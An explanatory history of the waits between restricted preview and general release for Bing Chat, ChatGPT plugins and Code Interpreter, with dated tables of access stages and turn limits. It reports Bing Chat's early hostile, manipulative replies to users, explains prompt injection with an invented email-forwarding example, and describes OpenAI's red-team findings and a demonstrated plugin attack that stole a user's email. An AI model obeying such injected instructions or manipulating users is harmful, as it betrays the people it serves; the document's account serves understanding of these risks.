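# How long language-model tools took to go from restricted preview to general release

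## What do "alpha", "beta", "preview" and "general availability" mean, and how is the wait measured?

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text and can, by itself, only write text in reply to a request. In 2023 and 2024 OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, three companies that build or sell such models, added tool features to their products that let a model search the web, run code, call another program or operate a computer. Often a company first gave a feature to a small group, or to a larger group under tight limits, and loosened the restrictions later. How long that took depends a good deal on which days one picks as the start and end, and the companies' labels are a poor guide to both.

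This history is mostly about seven features. Bing Chat was a chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine that answered questions using live search results. ChatGPT plugins connected OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, to outside services such as the travel site Expedia. Code Interpreter let ChatGPT write and run Python programs and work on files that a user uploaded. Browsing let ChatGPT open web pages and use them in its answers. Function calling lets a model reply with a structured request, which a software developer's program then carries out. GPTs are custom versions of ChatGPT that users build from instructions, extra documents and a choice of tools, without writing code. Computer use lets a model look at a screen, click and type. The names overlap a little, because OpenAI listed browsing and Code Interpreter among its plugins in the March 2023 ChatGPT release notes, alongside plugins from outside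 companies.

### Why a company might release a tool in stages

Real users do things that a company's own testers may not think of. In *ChatGPT plugins* (2023), the feature's launch post, OpenAI gave this as its reason for starting gradually. It wanted to study how people used plugins, what effects they had and what safety problems came up.

Releasing a tool in stages also limits harm, and a model's mistakes can do more harm when it has tools. In prompt injection, a model wrongly follows text in a web page, file or tool result as an instruction. The model receives the user's request and the contents of the page as one run of text, and it has no sure way to tell whose instructions to follow. A user might ask an assistant to summarise a page with a hidden line telling assistants to forward the reader's latest emails to a stranger. An assistant that can only write will at worst produce a misleading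 summary, but one that can also read and send email may forward the emails. If a company opens such a tool to five hundred people before fifty million, a successful attack has fewer victims and the company has a chance to see it early.

Limited computing capacity can also delay access. In 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said subscribers would get the GPT-4.5 model over several days. He had wanted to give it to all of them at once, but OpenAI would have had to set a very low cap on use, according to TechRadar's *Sam Altman tweets delay to ChatGPT-4.5 launch*.

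Companies can also sell early access. In February 2023 OpenAI listed it among the benefits of ChatGPT Plus, its paid subscription. A waiting list may also build interest, though a company has little reason to say so. Competition, by contrast, pushes companies towards short previews. Techzine's *Web browsing and plugins now available in beta for ChatGPT Plus* described OpenAI in May 2023 as rushing out new functions under pressure from Google and others, though this is a journalist's interpretation rather than OpenAI's own account.

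### What each company's labels mean

OpenAI set out its stages in a help article in May 2023, and several outlets summarised it. According to the fullest summary, TestingCatalog's *ChatGPT Alpha*, a feature starts in alpha with a small group of users, then moves to beta, where Plus subscribers can choose to switch it on. If it meets OpenAI's quality standards, it reaches general availability, meaning all ChatGPT users can use it. Entireweb's *ChatGPT Plugins And Web Browsing Beta Rollout For Plus Users* adds that OpenAI uses the first two stages to collect feedback so that it can improve the experience, make the feature more stable and bring it up to standard. Neither these summaries nor Techzine's shorter one mentions a safety test that a feature must pass to move up, even though the plugins launch post two months earlier gave safety as a large part of the reason for going slowly.

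In its terms for previews on Azure, its cloud computing business, Microsoft (2022) defined three release phases for two Azure services. In a private preview, Microsoft invites a few customers and offers no formal support. In a public preview, any customer with the right licence may try the feature, with support but without the usual service guarantees. At general availability, the feature is open to every licensed customer with full support. *Understand Azure preview features*, a Microsoft training page, says that Microsoft has to add customers to an allowlist for a private preview, while a public preview is open to everyone. Microsoft wrote both documents for business customers, so "preview" may not have meant the same thing on Bing Chat, a consumer product.

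Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the labels "research preview" and "beta" for its apps. Its *Available beta and research preview features* describes a research preview as an early look at something the company is still exploring and may change a lot, and a beta as further along and "stable enough for regular use". Developers reach Claude through an API (an interface that lets one program send requests to another). According to Anthropic's *Beta headers*, they must add a line with the beta's name to each request, and they get an error if their organisation lacks access to that beta. Developers no longer need the line once a feature reaches general availability, as Anthropic's *Release Notes* recorded for one search feature in August 2025.

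The same word can describe quite different situations. OpenAI's 2023 beta was for paying subscribers, while Microsoft's public preview, the nearest equivalent, was open to any licensed customer. Research previews differ even more. Microsoft's current Azure terms, from November 2026, class them as early access that customers may use only for internal testing and must keep confidential, whereas Anthropic advertises its research previews on a public help page. Even one company can be inconsistent. Anthropic's apps and API both had betas in 2025. That year, its developer page *Beta headers* described beta features as experimental and liable to break without notice, but the current help page for the apps describes betas as "stable enough for regular use".

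"General availability" is the loosest of the lot. OpenAI's 2023 definition was all ChatGPT users, yet four months later OpenAI announced that image input would be "generally available to Plus users". The company's habits in 2026 are looser again:

- OpenAI's *Catatan rilis*, the Indonesian edition of its release notes, marks the model GPT-6.1 Terra as generally available in October 2026, and every ChatGPT plan it lists is a paid or institutional one.
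- OpenAI's *Бележки към версията*, the Bulgarian edition, gives the same mark in November 2026 to an image classifier that only approved organisations may use.
- In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* put a platform for business agents in "limited general availability", where access depends partly on OpenAI's capacity to deliver it.

A label may also apply to the product that contains a feature. OpenAI added computer use to its Agents API in September 2026 and was still calling that API a public beta in October. Developers could use the feature from the first day, but only through the beta API.

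A company also has some legal reason to keep the preview label on a product after opening it to everybody. In its commercial cloud agreement, Microsoft supplies previews "as-is", excludes them from its warranties and keeps the right to discontinue them without notice. Microsoft also warns in its current terms that preview models may be more prone to harmful output and easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards, and it makes customers responsible for taking precautions.

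### Limits, dates and three answers to one question

A restricted preview is any stage at which only invited, waitlisted or otherwise selected users can use a feature. This restriction on who can use it is an access limit. A usage limit caps how much people with access can do. For example, in July 2023 OpenAI doubled the GPT-4 limit for Plus subscribers to 40 messages every three hours. A function limit restricts what the tool can do. For example, when OpenAI connected ChatGPT to Microsoft Teams for business customers in May 2026, one version could read messages but not write them.

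A widening is any step that loosens one of these limits or lets more people in. A company can change one limit without changing the others, for example by admitting every subscriber but keeping a tight message cap, or by lifting the cap for only a few testers. It can also change only the label, as OpenAI did in May 2026 when it removed the word "Beta" from ChatGPT's app directory and told customers that this was "a labeling update only".

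For that reason, each feature needs at least two kinds of date. An access date is the day a given group could start using the feature. A label date is the day the company stopped calling it a preview or a beta. Anthropic's developer betas are unusually easy to date because Anthropic normally puts the release date in the beta's name. Access dates are less precise. In 2023, OpenAI often announced that a feature would reach subscribers "over the next week", so two people with the same subscription could get it several days apart. Counting from the first day of each rollout is the simplest consistent rule, but it leaves an error of about a week, which matters much more for a ten-day wait than for a year-long one.

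The measured wait can vary widely depending on which date counts as general release. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a tool for reading spreadsheets and opens it to waitlisted testers on 1 March 2023. All paying users get it on 10 May, still marked as a beta. The company drops the beta label on 8 September and opens the tool to free users on 15 January 2024.

| End point | Date | Days since 1 March 2023 |
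|---|---|---|
| Access for all paying users | 10 May 2023 | 70 |
| Loss of the beta label | 8 September 2023 | 191 |
| Access for free users | 15 January 2024 | 320 |

All three figures are correct, so a writer can quote 70 days to make the company look hasty or 320 days to make it look careful. The middle figure most resembles "time to general availability", although nobody gained access to anything on the day that period ended.

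### Waits that have not ended

Some features never reach general availability. Anthropic tells users that "not every feature graduates", and Microsoft reserves the right never to move a preview to that stage. If a company withdrew a feature or still has it in preview, the wait has no end date, and statisticians call it censored.

Features that have not reached general release by the day of the count have no final wait to record. Slow features are the most likely to be in this group, so leaving it out removes mostly long waits and makes the typical wait look shorter than it was.

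The median, the middle value when the waits are put in order of length, can often include features that are still in preview or were withdrawn. In an invented example of five features, three reached general availability after 40, 90 and 150 days, a fourth is still in preview after 300 days, and the company permanently withdrew the fifth after 200 days. The median of the three finished waits is 90 days. With all five included, the order is 40, 90, 150, more than 300, never, and the median is 150 days. The withdrawn feature goes last because it will never reach general availability, regardless of when it was withdrawn. An average would require the fourth feature's final wait, and it could not include the fifth feature at all.

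This works less well when an unfinished wait is still short. If the fourth feature had been in preview for only 100 days, its wait might end the next day or last longer than 150 days, so the median would lie somewhere between 100 and 150 days. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard technique, gives a single figure in such cases (150 days here, if the withdrawn feature again counts as never arriving), but it assumes that the unfinished waits will turn out much like the finished ones. That is a strong assumption with seven features, five of them from OpenAI, so it is safer to report the range.

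If a company withdraws a feature and relaunches it two months later, people waiting for the general release have waited through the gap too. It makes sense to keep counting from the first opening and to give the length of the gap separately.

### Sorting the reasons that companies give

A company's announcements are the only source for why it loosened a limit, since the reason can't be inferred from dates. The stated reasons fall into six categories. The example sentences are invented.

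| Category | What counts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evidence | A test result, an incident rate or a specific fix | "The tool obeyed hidden instructions on 2 of 400 test pages, down from 31 in March, so we are opening it to all subscribers." |
| Safety assurance | A general statement about safeguards, with no result | "We have strengthened our protections and are ready to welcome more people." |
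| Demand | Requests from users or customers, or heavy use | "Developers have asked us for this since launch day." |
| Computing capacity | Servers, load or cost | "New servers came online this week, so we are raising the daily limit." |
| Product quality | Speed, reliability or usefulness | "The tool now answers in half the time and rarely crashes." |
| None given | A widening with no reason attached | "The tool is available to everyone from today." |

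The most important distinction is between the first two categories, and it depends on whether an outsider could in principle check the statement. A statement describing a specific fix meets that test, but it is weaker than a test result because readers learn what the company changed, not whether the change worked. An announcement can also belong in several categories. In its launch post for plugins, OpenAI explained the slow start by the need to study safety, then reported in the next paragraph that users had been asking for plugins since ChatGPT came out.

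These categories are based on companies' public statements, which may not reflect their motives. If a company ran careful tests but published none of them, its announcement still goes under "none given".

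## How quickly did Microsoft loosen Bing Chat's limits?

Microsoft loosened the limits on how much people could say to Bing Chat much faster than it moved the chatbot through release stages that look fairly cautious. It opened Bing Chat to people on a waitlist on 7 February 2023, dropped the waitlist after 86 days and removed the preview label 297 days after launch. It introduced the limits ten days after launch because long conversations had been going badly wrong, and 39 days later it allowed conversations four times as long.

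### From waitlist to general availability

Microsoft launched the new Bing as a "limited preview". Anyone could try sample queries, but people had to join a waitlist to chat freely. Microsoft promised to let in millions of them within weeks. Over a million signed up in the first 48 hours, according to Digital Trends' *Microsoft is slowly lifting Bing Chat's restrictive turn limits* (2023).

Bing Chat's waitlist had probably stopped delaying the typical newcomer by mid-March 2023, well before Microsoft abolished it. *Microsoft opens its Bing chatbot to basically everyone* (Morris, 2023) reported on 16 March that newcomers still had to join the list but got in almost at once. Microsoft was more cautious the next day, telling TechRadar for *Everyone can now use the ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023) that the product was still in preview and that it was running tests that "may accelerate access" for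 some users. Nobody could rely on instant access until 4 May, when Microsoft moved to what it called an "open preview".

Two limits on access remained after the waitlist ended. People needed a Microsoft account until 17 May, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft makes it much easier to use ChatGPT-powered Bing* (2023), and after that, those who weren't signed in got only five turns per conversation. Chrome and Safari users had to wait until late July, when some of them first got access, according to Morris (2023) in *Microsoft rolls Bing Chat out to a wider audience*.

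| Stage | Date | Days since launch |
|---|---|---|
| Limited preview with a waitlist | 7 February 2023 | 0 |
| Waitlist still running, but with almost no wait | 16 March 2023 | 37 |
| Open preview, no waitlist | 4 May 2023 | 86 |
| Use without a Microsoft account | 17 May 2023 | 99 |
| First Chrome and Safari users | 25 July 2023 | 168 |
| General availability, as Copilot | 1 December 2023 | 297 |

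In November, Microsoft (2023) announced that Bing Chat and Bing Chat Enterprise, the version for employers, would both be renamed Copilot and leave preview on 1 December. The 297-day wait applies only to the consumer product, because Microsoft did not offer a business version in its February launch post.

The general-release label gave ordinary users no new access. According to Microsoft's announcement, businesses gained standard licence terms and a commitment to protect customers against copyright claims, and organisations whose rules forbid preview software could use the product for the first time.

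Microsoft explained the May widening mainly by the product's popularity. In its post, it thanked customers for "tremendous customer adoption, engagement and feedback" and reported over half a billion chats in 90 days, more than 200 million generated images and 100 million daily users of Bing as a whole. It also said that Microsoft and OpenAI had continued to add protections based on what they saw in the preview. This passage is a safety assurance, since it reports no results and its list of problems still being worked on (misinformation and disinformation, content blocking, data safety, harmful or discriminatory content) repeats the one in the February launch post, in the same order and nearly the same words. In the December announcement, Microsoft again cited adoption, with "billions of prompts and responses", along with the new business terms.

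### Why the caps appeared ten days after launch

Bing Chat started with no limit on conversation length, and within days users were publishing its hostile and erratic replies. *Bing Unbound*, a roundup from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the best-known case, in which the chatbot declared its love for a New York Times reporter and told him that he and his wife did not love each other. Microsoft had withdrawn an earlier chatbot within days of launch after it produced racist abuse (Fortune, 2023). This time Microsoft kept Bing Chat running and limited the length of conversations.

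In *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*, Microsoft gave its first explanation of why chats of 15 or more questions could go wrong. It said the model could lose track of which question it was answering and sometimes copied the tone of the person writing to it.

Both faults make sense given how the product worked. For each reply, the model received the user's new message, the recent conversation, Microsoft's standing instructions and some search results, and it wrote a likely continuation. After twenty rude exchanges, a likely continuation is another rude one. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran advertising and web services at Microsoft, described a worse version to the programmer Simon Willison (*Thoughts and impressions of AI-assisted search from Bing*, 2023). He said that if a user kept writing rude or strange things, the model lost track of "who said what" and started predicting the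 user's next line instead of replying to the last one.

On 17 February Microsoft capped conversations at five turns each and daily use at 50 turns. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* that after the fifth turn a user would have to start a new topic, with the earlier conversation cleared so that the model "won't get confused". The session cap directly addressed the chatbot's bad temper, which had little time to build up in five turns. The daily cap is harder to explain, because it didn't shorten conversations and a user could still have ten unpleasant ones a day. Microsoft gave no separate reason for it. Two plausible reasons are saving computing power and slowing down people who were provoking the chatbot on purpose.

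The five-turn limit was also well below the 15 turns at which Microsoft had said the trouble occurred. The company defended the limit with data showing that the vast majority of users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Willison noticed that Microsoft had also added aggressive filters at about the same time, which ended a conversation when someone encouraged Bing to talk about its opinions or feelings.

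Microsoft wrote in *The new Bing and Edge – Increasing Limits on Chat Sessions* that long and intricate chats are "not something we would typically find with internal testing", and that it ran a preview with a limited group in order to find such cases. This is a sound argument for restricted previews, but a weaker defence for not catching the problem before launch. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), a description of its safety work last updated in April, experts had gone through numerous rounds of trying to break the product before the preview. A user who is rude for a long time is not a very unusual attacker, but Parakhin called this a line of attack that "we missed initially".

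Evidence of the fault was available eleven weeks before launch. Microsoft had quietly tried the chatbot in India, and perhaps elsewhere, and in November 2022 a user posted a very similar conversation in a public support thread. Willison guesses that the post was so incomprehensible that nobody passed it up to the right team. The conversation came from a public trial, so it doesn't contradict what Microsoft wrote about internal testing. According to later press reports, OpenAI had also warned Microsoft.

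### Every change to the turn limits

| Date | Turns per session | Turns per day | Days since first cap | Reason Microsoft gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2023 | 5 | 50 | 0 | Long chats confused the model |
| 21 February 2023 | 6 | 60 | 4 | Users wanted longer chats |
| 24 February 2023 | 6 | 100 | 7 | None new; promised on 21 February |
| 4 March 2023 | 8 | 100 | 15 | None on the day; a new prompt named beforehand |
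| 7 March 2023 | 8 | 120 | 18 | None |
| 8 March 2023 | 10 | 120 | 19 | Progress with "quality of experience" |
| 13 March 2023 | 15 | 150 | 24 | None |
| 28 March 2023 | 20 | 200 | 39 | A weekend's test seemed to go well |
| 1 June 2023 | 30 | 300 | 104 | None |
| 16 January 2024 | Not mentioned | No cap | 333 | None |

Most of these dates come from tweets by Microsoft executives. Their dates are more exact than those in the company's release notes, but a tweet can come after the change it mentions. A few of the dates need explaining.

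Microsoft first raised Bing Chat's limits four days after introducing them, although its own post says five days had passed since its last update. Comeau (2023) dates the first cap to Friday 17 February and the increase to Tuesday 21 February. Comeau had published an article with the old limits that same Tuesday and had to update it.

Microsoft raised the session limit from six turns to eight on or very close to 3 or 4 March. Its release notes of 3 March still give six, but Neowin's *Bing Chat now has eight turns for each session* (2023) reports that Parakhin confirmed eight in a tweet dated 4 March. The daily cap of 120 came before the ten-turn session, although the two are usually paired. Neowin's *Bing Chat now has 120 daily turns* (2023) reports that Parakhin mentioned the cap on 7 March while apologising for a fault that had briefly put users back to six turns. He called eight and 120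 "the normal", which suggests that the higher daily cap slightly predated his tweet.

Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, announced limits of 15 chat turns per session and 150 per day on 13 March, in a tweet that OnMSFT's *Microsoft ups Bing Chat's daily chat turn limit to 150* (2023) reproduces. Microsoft's *Bing Preview Release Notes* (2023) listed the change about four days later. The increase to 20 and 200 began as a test on the last weekend of March, and the table gives the day on which Jordi Ribas, Bing's head of engineering, said the rollout had finished, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft adds a history feature in Bing Chat* (2023). Counting from the start of the test would shorten the interval by about two days.

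The January 2024 date is the least certain. CentrumXP's *Microsoft Copilot bez dziennego limitu interakcji* (2024) recounts that Michael Schechter, another Bing vice president, was answering a user who asked whether free Copilot had a daily limit. The cap was gone by 16 January, but it may have been removed earlier.

Up to the end of March, Microsoft loosened at least one of the caps every five or six days on average. The next increase took 65 days, and the one after that took another 229. The table slightly understates the early loosening because it counts only turns. From 24 February, ordinary searches no longer counted towards the daily cap, so people who both searched and chatted gained more than the extra 40 turns.

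### The reasons given along the way

The first increase is the clearest case of Microsoft responding to demand. The company wrote that many users wanted "a return of longer chats" and, again citing usage data, said that six turns per conversation and 60 a day would cover the natural daily use of the vast majority. It also said it was still working out how to bring longer chats back responsibly. Microsoft therefore raised the limit before announcing any fix, though only by one turn per conversation.

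On 24 February Parakhin announced a fix, a new tagging system that he called a prerequisite for "Prompt v96", a new version of Microsoft's standing instructions to the model. The new prompt was in turn a "pre-requisite for increasing the number-of-turns limit", according to the tweets in Neowin's *Bing Chat now supports 100 daily turns in Microsoft's latest update* (2023). Parakhin did not explain what the tags did. They may have marked which lines came from the user, so that the model would not confuse the speakers, but this is a guess.

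The new prompt began reaching users on 28 February. In its 3 March release notes, Microsoft said it had improved behaviours that had made replies "appear defensive or adversarial" or had constrained them unnecessarily. Microsoft raised the session limit to eight turns at about the same time. This is the only loosening in the table for which Microsoft named a specific fix in advance, so it counts as safety evidence, though of the weaker sort because Microsoft gave no figures for hostile replies before or after. The prompt also relaxed some constraints, so it was not purely a safety measure.

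Microsoft explained the later increases in less detail. On 8 March Mehdi wrote that steady progress with "quality of experience" had given the company the confidence to expand its testing. Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* (2023) pointed out that he offered no specifics, but still took the increase as a sign that the developers no longer expected the strange replies of the first week. On 13 March Mehdi gave no reason. According to that week's release notes, the chatbot's "Creative" setting could now take in more context, which allowed longer conversations, but the notes did not give this as the reason for the higher cap.

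Microsoft then spent a weekend testing limits of 20 turns per session and 200 per day. Schechter said the company was doing this "to see how things go", according to Neowin's *Microsoft Bing Chat is testing 200 daily turns and 20 in-session turns*. Afterwards he said everything looked to be working well, according to Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat's session limit* (2023). He did not say what Microsoft had measured or what would have counted as a bad result.

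The results of the 13 March increase to 15 turns mattered most, because Microsoft had said in February that trouble began at 15 questions or more, and every earlier cap had kept conversations below that point. The cap later rose to 20, which let users go past it. Coverage of the later increases does not mention a widespread return of the February behaviour, which is some evidence that the repairs held. But the press may also have reported fewer bad replies because the chatbot was no longer news.

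By June, Microsoft had stopped giving reasons for the increases. Okemwa (2023) reported in *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* that Ribas introduced the new limits of 30 turns per conversation and 300 per day with the words "Good news". The release notes listed only the new numbers.

### Bots, browsers and paying customers

The caps gradually came to serve other purposes. As early as March, Parakhin said of the daily limit that "you really only run out if you are scraping or something", according to Neowin's report on the eight-turn sessions. Scraping means using a program to collect a service's output in bulk. In September, some users asked for 40 or 50 turns per conversation, for research papers among other things, according to OnMSFT's *Microsoft executive says nobody hits the conversation limit of 30* (2023). Parakhin replied that "nobody hits 30" and that the cap was by then "more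 of a bot throttling mechanism" and a reminder to start afresh when the topic changed. In the full tweet, which Search Engine Roundtable (2023) reproduces, he added that Microsoft could automate the reminder, but that this would need an extra call to the model and slow the chatbot.

He was answering people who wanted more, so "nobody" can't be literally right. But if he was roughly right, by the autumn the session cap was about traffic and speed and had little to do with hostile replies.

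Cost may have influenced the limits from the start. Search Engine Land's *Bing Chat increases chat turns, adds visuals to travel queries* attributed the slow increases to the expense of running such tools and predicted that the limits would eventually disappear. This is the outlet's interpretation, and Microsoft did not give cost as a reason for any of the increases. Still, cost would explain the daily cap better than the safety account does.

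Microsoft also used the cap to steer people towards its own products. When it let signed-out visitors in, in May, it gave them five turns and told them to sign in for longer conversations. Safety may have been a reason, because Microsoft's April document lists the sign-in requirement among its protections, saying that it discourages abuse and lets the company act against people who break the rules. Safety doesn't explain the limits Microsoft set in July, because long conversations are no more likely to go wrong in Chrome or Safari than in Edge. Chrome and Safari users had to sign in and still got only five turns and 2,000 characters per message, while Edge users got 30 turns and 4,000 characters. Morris noted that Chrome and Safari users also saw regular prompts to download Edge.

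Microsoft dropped the daily cap for free users just as it began selling Copilot Pro, a $20-a-month subscription, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft lifts free Copilot daily limit* (2024). It charged for priority access to newer models and faster image creation rather than for more chats. Schechter gave no reason for dropping the cap. He said only that the company still watched for "scraping and other inauthentic behavior", which Parakhin had said ten months earlier the daily limit was meant to guard against.

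Business users could eventually pay to avoid the turn limits. On 2 April 2024, 410 days after the first cap, Microsoft removed both the daily and the per-conversation limits for customers of Copilot for Microsoft 365, its paid assistant for office software. In mid-2024, Microsoft's *Features in Copilot* still listed limits of 300 chats a day and 30 turns per chat for people with a work account but no such licence. The paying customers also had a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, which may have handled long conversations better. But Microsoft did not give this as the reason, and it is hard to see the limits as mainly a safety measure when customers could remove them by buying a licence.

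### Did fixes or user pressure loosen the limits?

Journalists at the time tended to credit users for the looser limits. Windows Central reported in *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* that feedback had convinced Microsoft to make the first increase, and Digital Trends attributed it to "user interest". They were right about that increase, since Microsoft gave much the same reason and had no fix to cite.

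In the following weeks, Microsoft behaved like a company that thought a fault might come back. It raised the cap from six turns to eight only when a new prompt was in place, having said beforehand that the prompt had to come first. It then moved in small steps and tried the largest of them over a weekend before keeping it. User pressure explains too little of this, because people had asked for longer chats from the day the cap arrived, and if their requests had been enough, Microsoft could have gone straight back to 15 or 20 turns. The September exchange also supports this reading, since users asked for more and Parakhin defended the cap.

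Until at least the end of March, Microsoft most likely loosened the limits in response to demand, at a speed that depended on its repairs to the chatbot. Demand and repairs explain little of what happened after that. By June, people had largely stopped discussing hostile replies, and the remaining differences in turn limits depended on the user's browser, account and licence.

Microsoft had a way to measure how well the repairs worked. Its April document describes an automated system for measuring harmful content in conversations. Specialists wrote templates for chats that might go wrong, and a second chatbot used them to play a user talking to Bing. GPT-4 then labelled the conversations, following guidelines adapted from those of expert linguists, which Microsoft refined until the model's labels agreed well with human ones. The company used the labels to calculate a score for how well Bing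 avoided harmful replies. It said it updated these measurements whenever the product or one of its protections, which included the turn cap, changed. By that account, Microsoft should have had before-and-after scores for several of the steps in the table, but the document doesn't include any.

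## How long did plugins and Code Interpreter stay restricted?

OpenAI announced third-party plugins and Code Interpreter together on 23 March 2023. ChatGPT Plus subscribers got plugins after 50 days and Code Interpreter after 105. Plugins never left beta, and OpenAI shut them down 383 days after the announcement. Code Interpreter became a regular part of the paid product in autumn 2023, though OpenAI did not record the date it left beta. OpenAI had cited safety test results as one reason for starting slowly, but it published no such results when it expanded access.

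### Two tools in one announcement

According to OpenAI's launch post, a developer building a third-party plugin needed an API for the model to call, a standard description of what the API could do, and a short file with the plugin's name and purpose. Users chose which plugins to switch on when they started a conversation. ChatGPT then added those plugins' descriptions to the model's input, and the model decided whether to call one based on the user's request. For example, if a user had switched on OpenTable, a restaurant-booking service, and asked for a table for two on Friday, the model would write a request in the format specified in OpenTable's description. ChatGPT would send the request, and the model would use the reply in its answer.

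Code Interpreter ran the model's Python programs on OpenAI's computers, in a sealed-off environment (a sandbox) without internet access. The Python session stayed open for the length of the conversation, up to a time limit, so the model could read the output of one program and build on it in the next. A user could upload a spreadsheet, ask for a chart and download the result. OpenAI found in its first user studies that the tool was especially useful for mathematics, analysing and plotting data, and converting files between formats.

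OpenAI started with plugins from twelve outside companies, including Expedia, Instacart, Slack and Zapier. On the day of the announcement, it began admitting users and developers from a waitlist, giving priority to a small, unspecified number of developers and Plus subscribers. Ethan Mollick, a management professor at the Wharton School, had early access to Code Interpreter as a researcher (Pastis, 2023, *Wharton professor says 'things that took me weeks…'*).

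In its launch post, OpenAI promised access on a larger scale "as we learn more" for ChatGPT users, for developers who wanted to build plugins and, after the alpha, for API customers who wanted to use plugins in their own products. For the API customers, it tied the timing to what it learned from real use and to further improvements in its safety systems. It set no dates and did not specify anything it had to learn, or any test plugins had to pass, before the next group got access.

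### What the red team found

Before the launch, OpenAI had asked its own staff and outside collaborators to attack plugins (red-teaming). They found that plugins released without safeguards could carry out "sophisticated prompt injection", send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse information users sent them. OpenAI said it was using the findings to design safeguards and "to inform our decision to gradually deploy access to plugins".

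That is a more specific reason for a restriction than Microsoft gave for most of its changes to Bing Chat. But OpenAI did not report how often the attacks worked, or how many still worked with the safeguards on. Outsiders could see why the company might start with a small group, but they had no initial figure to compare with later ones when the group grew.

The findings were also about plugins, not Code Interpreter. OpenAI's main concern about Code Interpreter, according to the launch post, was that code written by the model might have unintended effects outside the sandbox. OpenAI addressed this with the network controls and a limit on the resources each session could use.

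Some of OpenAI's testers had already tried something like plugins. Andrew White, a professor of chemical engineering and one of about 50 people OpenAI hired to test GPT-4, connected the model to sources such as scientific papers and got it to suggest a compound that could act as a chemical weapon, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI's red team* (2023). White did this in 2022 as part of a test of the model itself, so it may not be one of the exercises OpenAI meant in the launch post.

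On 19 May 2023, a week after plugins opened to all Plus subscribers, *Let ChatGPT visit a website and have your email stolen* (Willison, 2023) described a prompt injection attack demonstrated by the security researcher Johann Rehberger. ChatGPT used one plugin to open a web page that contained an attacker's instructions. It followed them, fetched the user's latest email through a second plugin and sent the contents to an outside address. Willison had not seen a working attack of this kind on plugins before. OpenAI's testers had seen one, or something close to it, but the safeguards in place by May evidently did not stop it.

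### Fifty days and 105 days

| Date | Days since announcement | Third-party plugins | Code Interpreter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 March 2023 | 0 | Alpha, with a waitlist | Alpha, with a waitlist |
| 12 May 2023 | 50 | Beta for all Plus subscribers | Still in alpha |
| 6 July 2023 | 105 | Still in beta | Beta for all Plus subscribers |
| 28 August 2023 | 158 | Still in beta | New name; unlimited use for Enterprise customers |
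| 6 November 2023 | 228 | Gone from ChatGPT's home screen | Part of the default GPT-4 model |
| 19 March 2024 | 362 | No new conversations | In ordinary use |
| 9 April 2024 | 383 | Closed | In ordinary use |

Both beta dates mark the start of a rollout that OpenAI expected to take a week, so some subscribers waited up to 57 days for plugins or 112 days for Code Interpreter. Pastis dates Code Interpreter's release to Friday 7 July, a day later than OpenAI's release notes, which is consistent with a gradual rollout.

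OpenAI announced the May expansion in a tweet, which Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* reproduces. Web browsing and plugins were "moving from alpha to beta", and subscribers would have more than 70 plugins to choose from. The new plugins covered chess, recipes, live football scores and nutrition, among other subjects, according to VentureBeat. The beta removed the access limit for subscribers, but developers who wanted to build a plugin still had to join a waitlist.

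In the release notes, OpenAI told subscribers that they were getting "early access to experimental new features, which may change during development". It explained how to switch the features on and linked to the help article on its release stages. It did not say why it was opening plugins that week, and it did not mention the red-team findings or anything it had learned from seven weeks of alpha testing, although it had said in March that wider access would depend on what it learned.

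The May beta did not include Code Interpreter, which surprised people who had read about it in the same launch post as plugins. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *Code Interpreter plugin is nowhere to be found*, subscribers said they could not find it. One asked for a partial refund until it arrived, complaining that others paid the same price and had it. Another said that the waitlist form had once included an option for Code Interpreter, and that OpenAI had closed the form when it opened the beta for browsing and plugins. If so, Code Interpreter became harder for newcomers to get on 12 May, because they could no longer apply for it.

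In July, OpenAI wrote that Code Interpreter could run code, analyse data, make charts, edit files and do mathematics, and that Plus subscribers could switch it on in their settings. At first it worked only in the web version of ChatGPT. As in May, OpenAI gave no test results, no report on the alpha and no reason for the timing, so this report puts both expansions of access in the category "none given".

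OpenAI switched browsing off on 3 July, three days before it opened Code Interpreter to all subscribers, because browsing sometimes showed web content in ways the company did not want. On 14 July it also took Code Interpreter offline for a little over nine hours, according to OpenAI's *Code Interpreter is currently under maintenance* (2023). Logan Kilpatrick, who handled developer relations at OpenAI, tweeted that the team was fixing "stuff" and added "This is why we do Beta's!" (Search Engine Journal, 2023). He did not say what had gone wrong. His remark fits OpenAI's formal account of its beta stage, which emphasizes feedback and stability more than safety tests.

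People who got the tool tended to like it. Mollick told Fortune that it made fewer things up than ChatGPT alone, because Python returns an error message when the code is wrong. He wrote that he would no longer do a data project without it, though he also wrote that human supervision was "still vital". From early August, OpenAI loosened one of the tool's limits by letting subscribers upload several files at once and ask questions across all of them.

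### Why did Code Interpreter wait twice as long?

OpenAI did not explain the difference, and neither does any source found for this history. Either of the two most obvious explanations, risk or demand, would have led to the opposite order.

If OpenAI had opened the safer feature first, it would probably have been Code Interpreter. The worst items on the red team's list, such as fraudulent emails and the misuse of a user's information, require a connection to the outside world, which third-party plugins provided and Code Interpreter's sandbox did not. OpenAI may have judged the risks differently. In the launch post it called third-party plugins a "safety-first method" of connecting its models to the outside world, and code written by a model might escape from the sandbox. But the company never said that the sandbox needed another two months of work.

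Demand doesn't do much to explain the timing either. Many people in the forum thread wanted Code Interpreter more than they wanted plugins, and one called it the only useful plugin. They weren't a representative sample, because people who don't miss a feature rarely post about it. Still, Willison wrote in June, in *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, that he used browsing and Code Interpreter every day and had not yet found a third-party plugin that he kept using.

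Cost and engineering seem more likely reasons for the restriction. When ChatGPT called Expedia, Expedia's computers did most of the extra work. With Code Interpreter, OpenAI had to do that work itself, running a separate Python session for each conversation and storing the user's files until the session ended. Expanding from a few testers to every subscriber would have required much more equipment and created many more ways for the system to fail, and the July outage suggests that some of those failures occurred.

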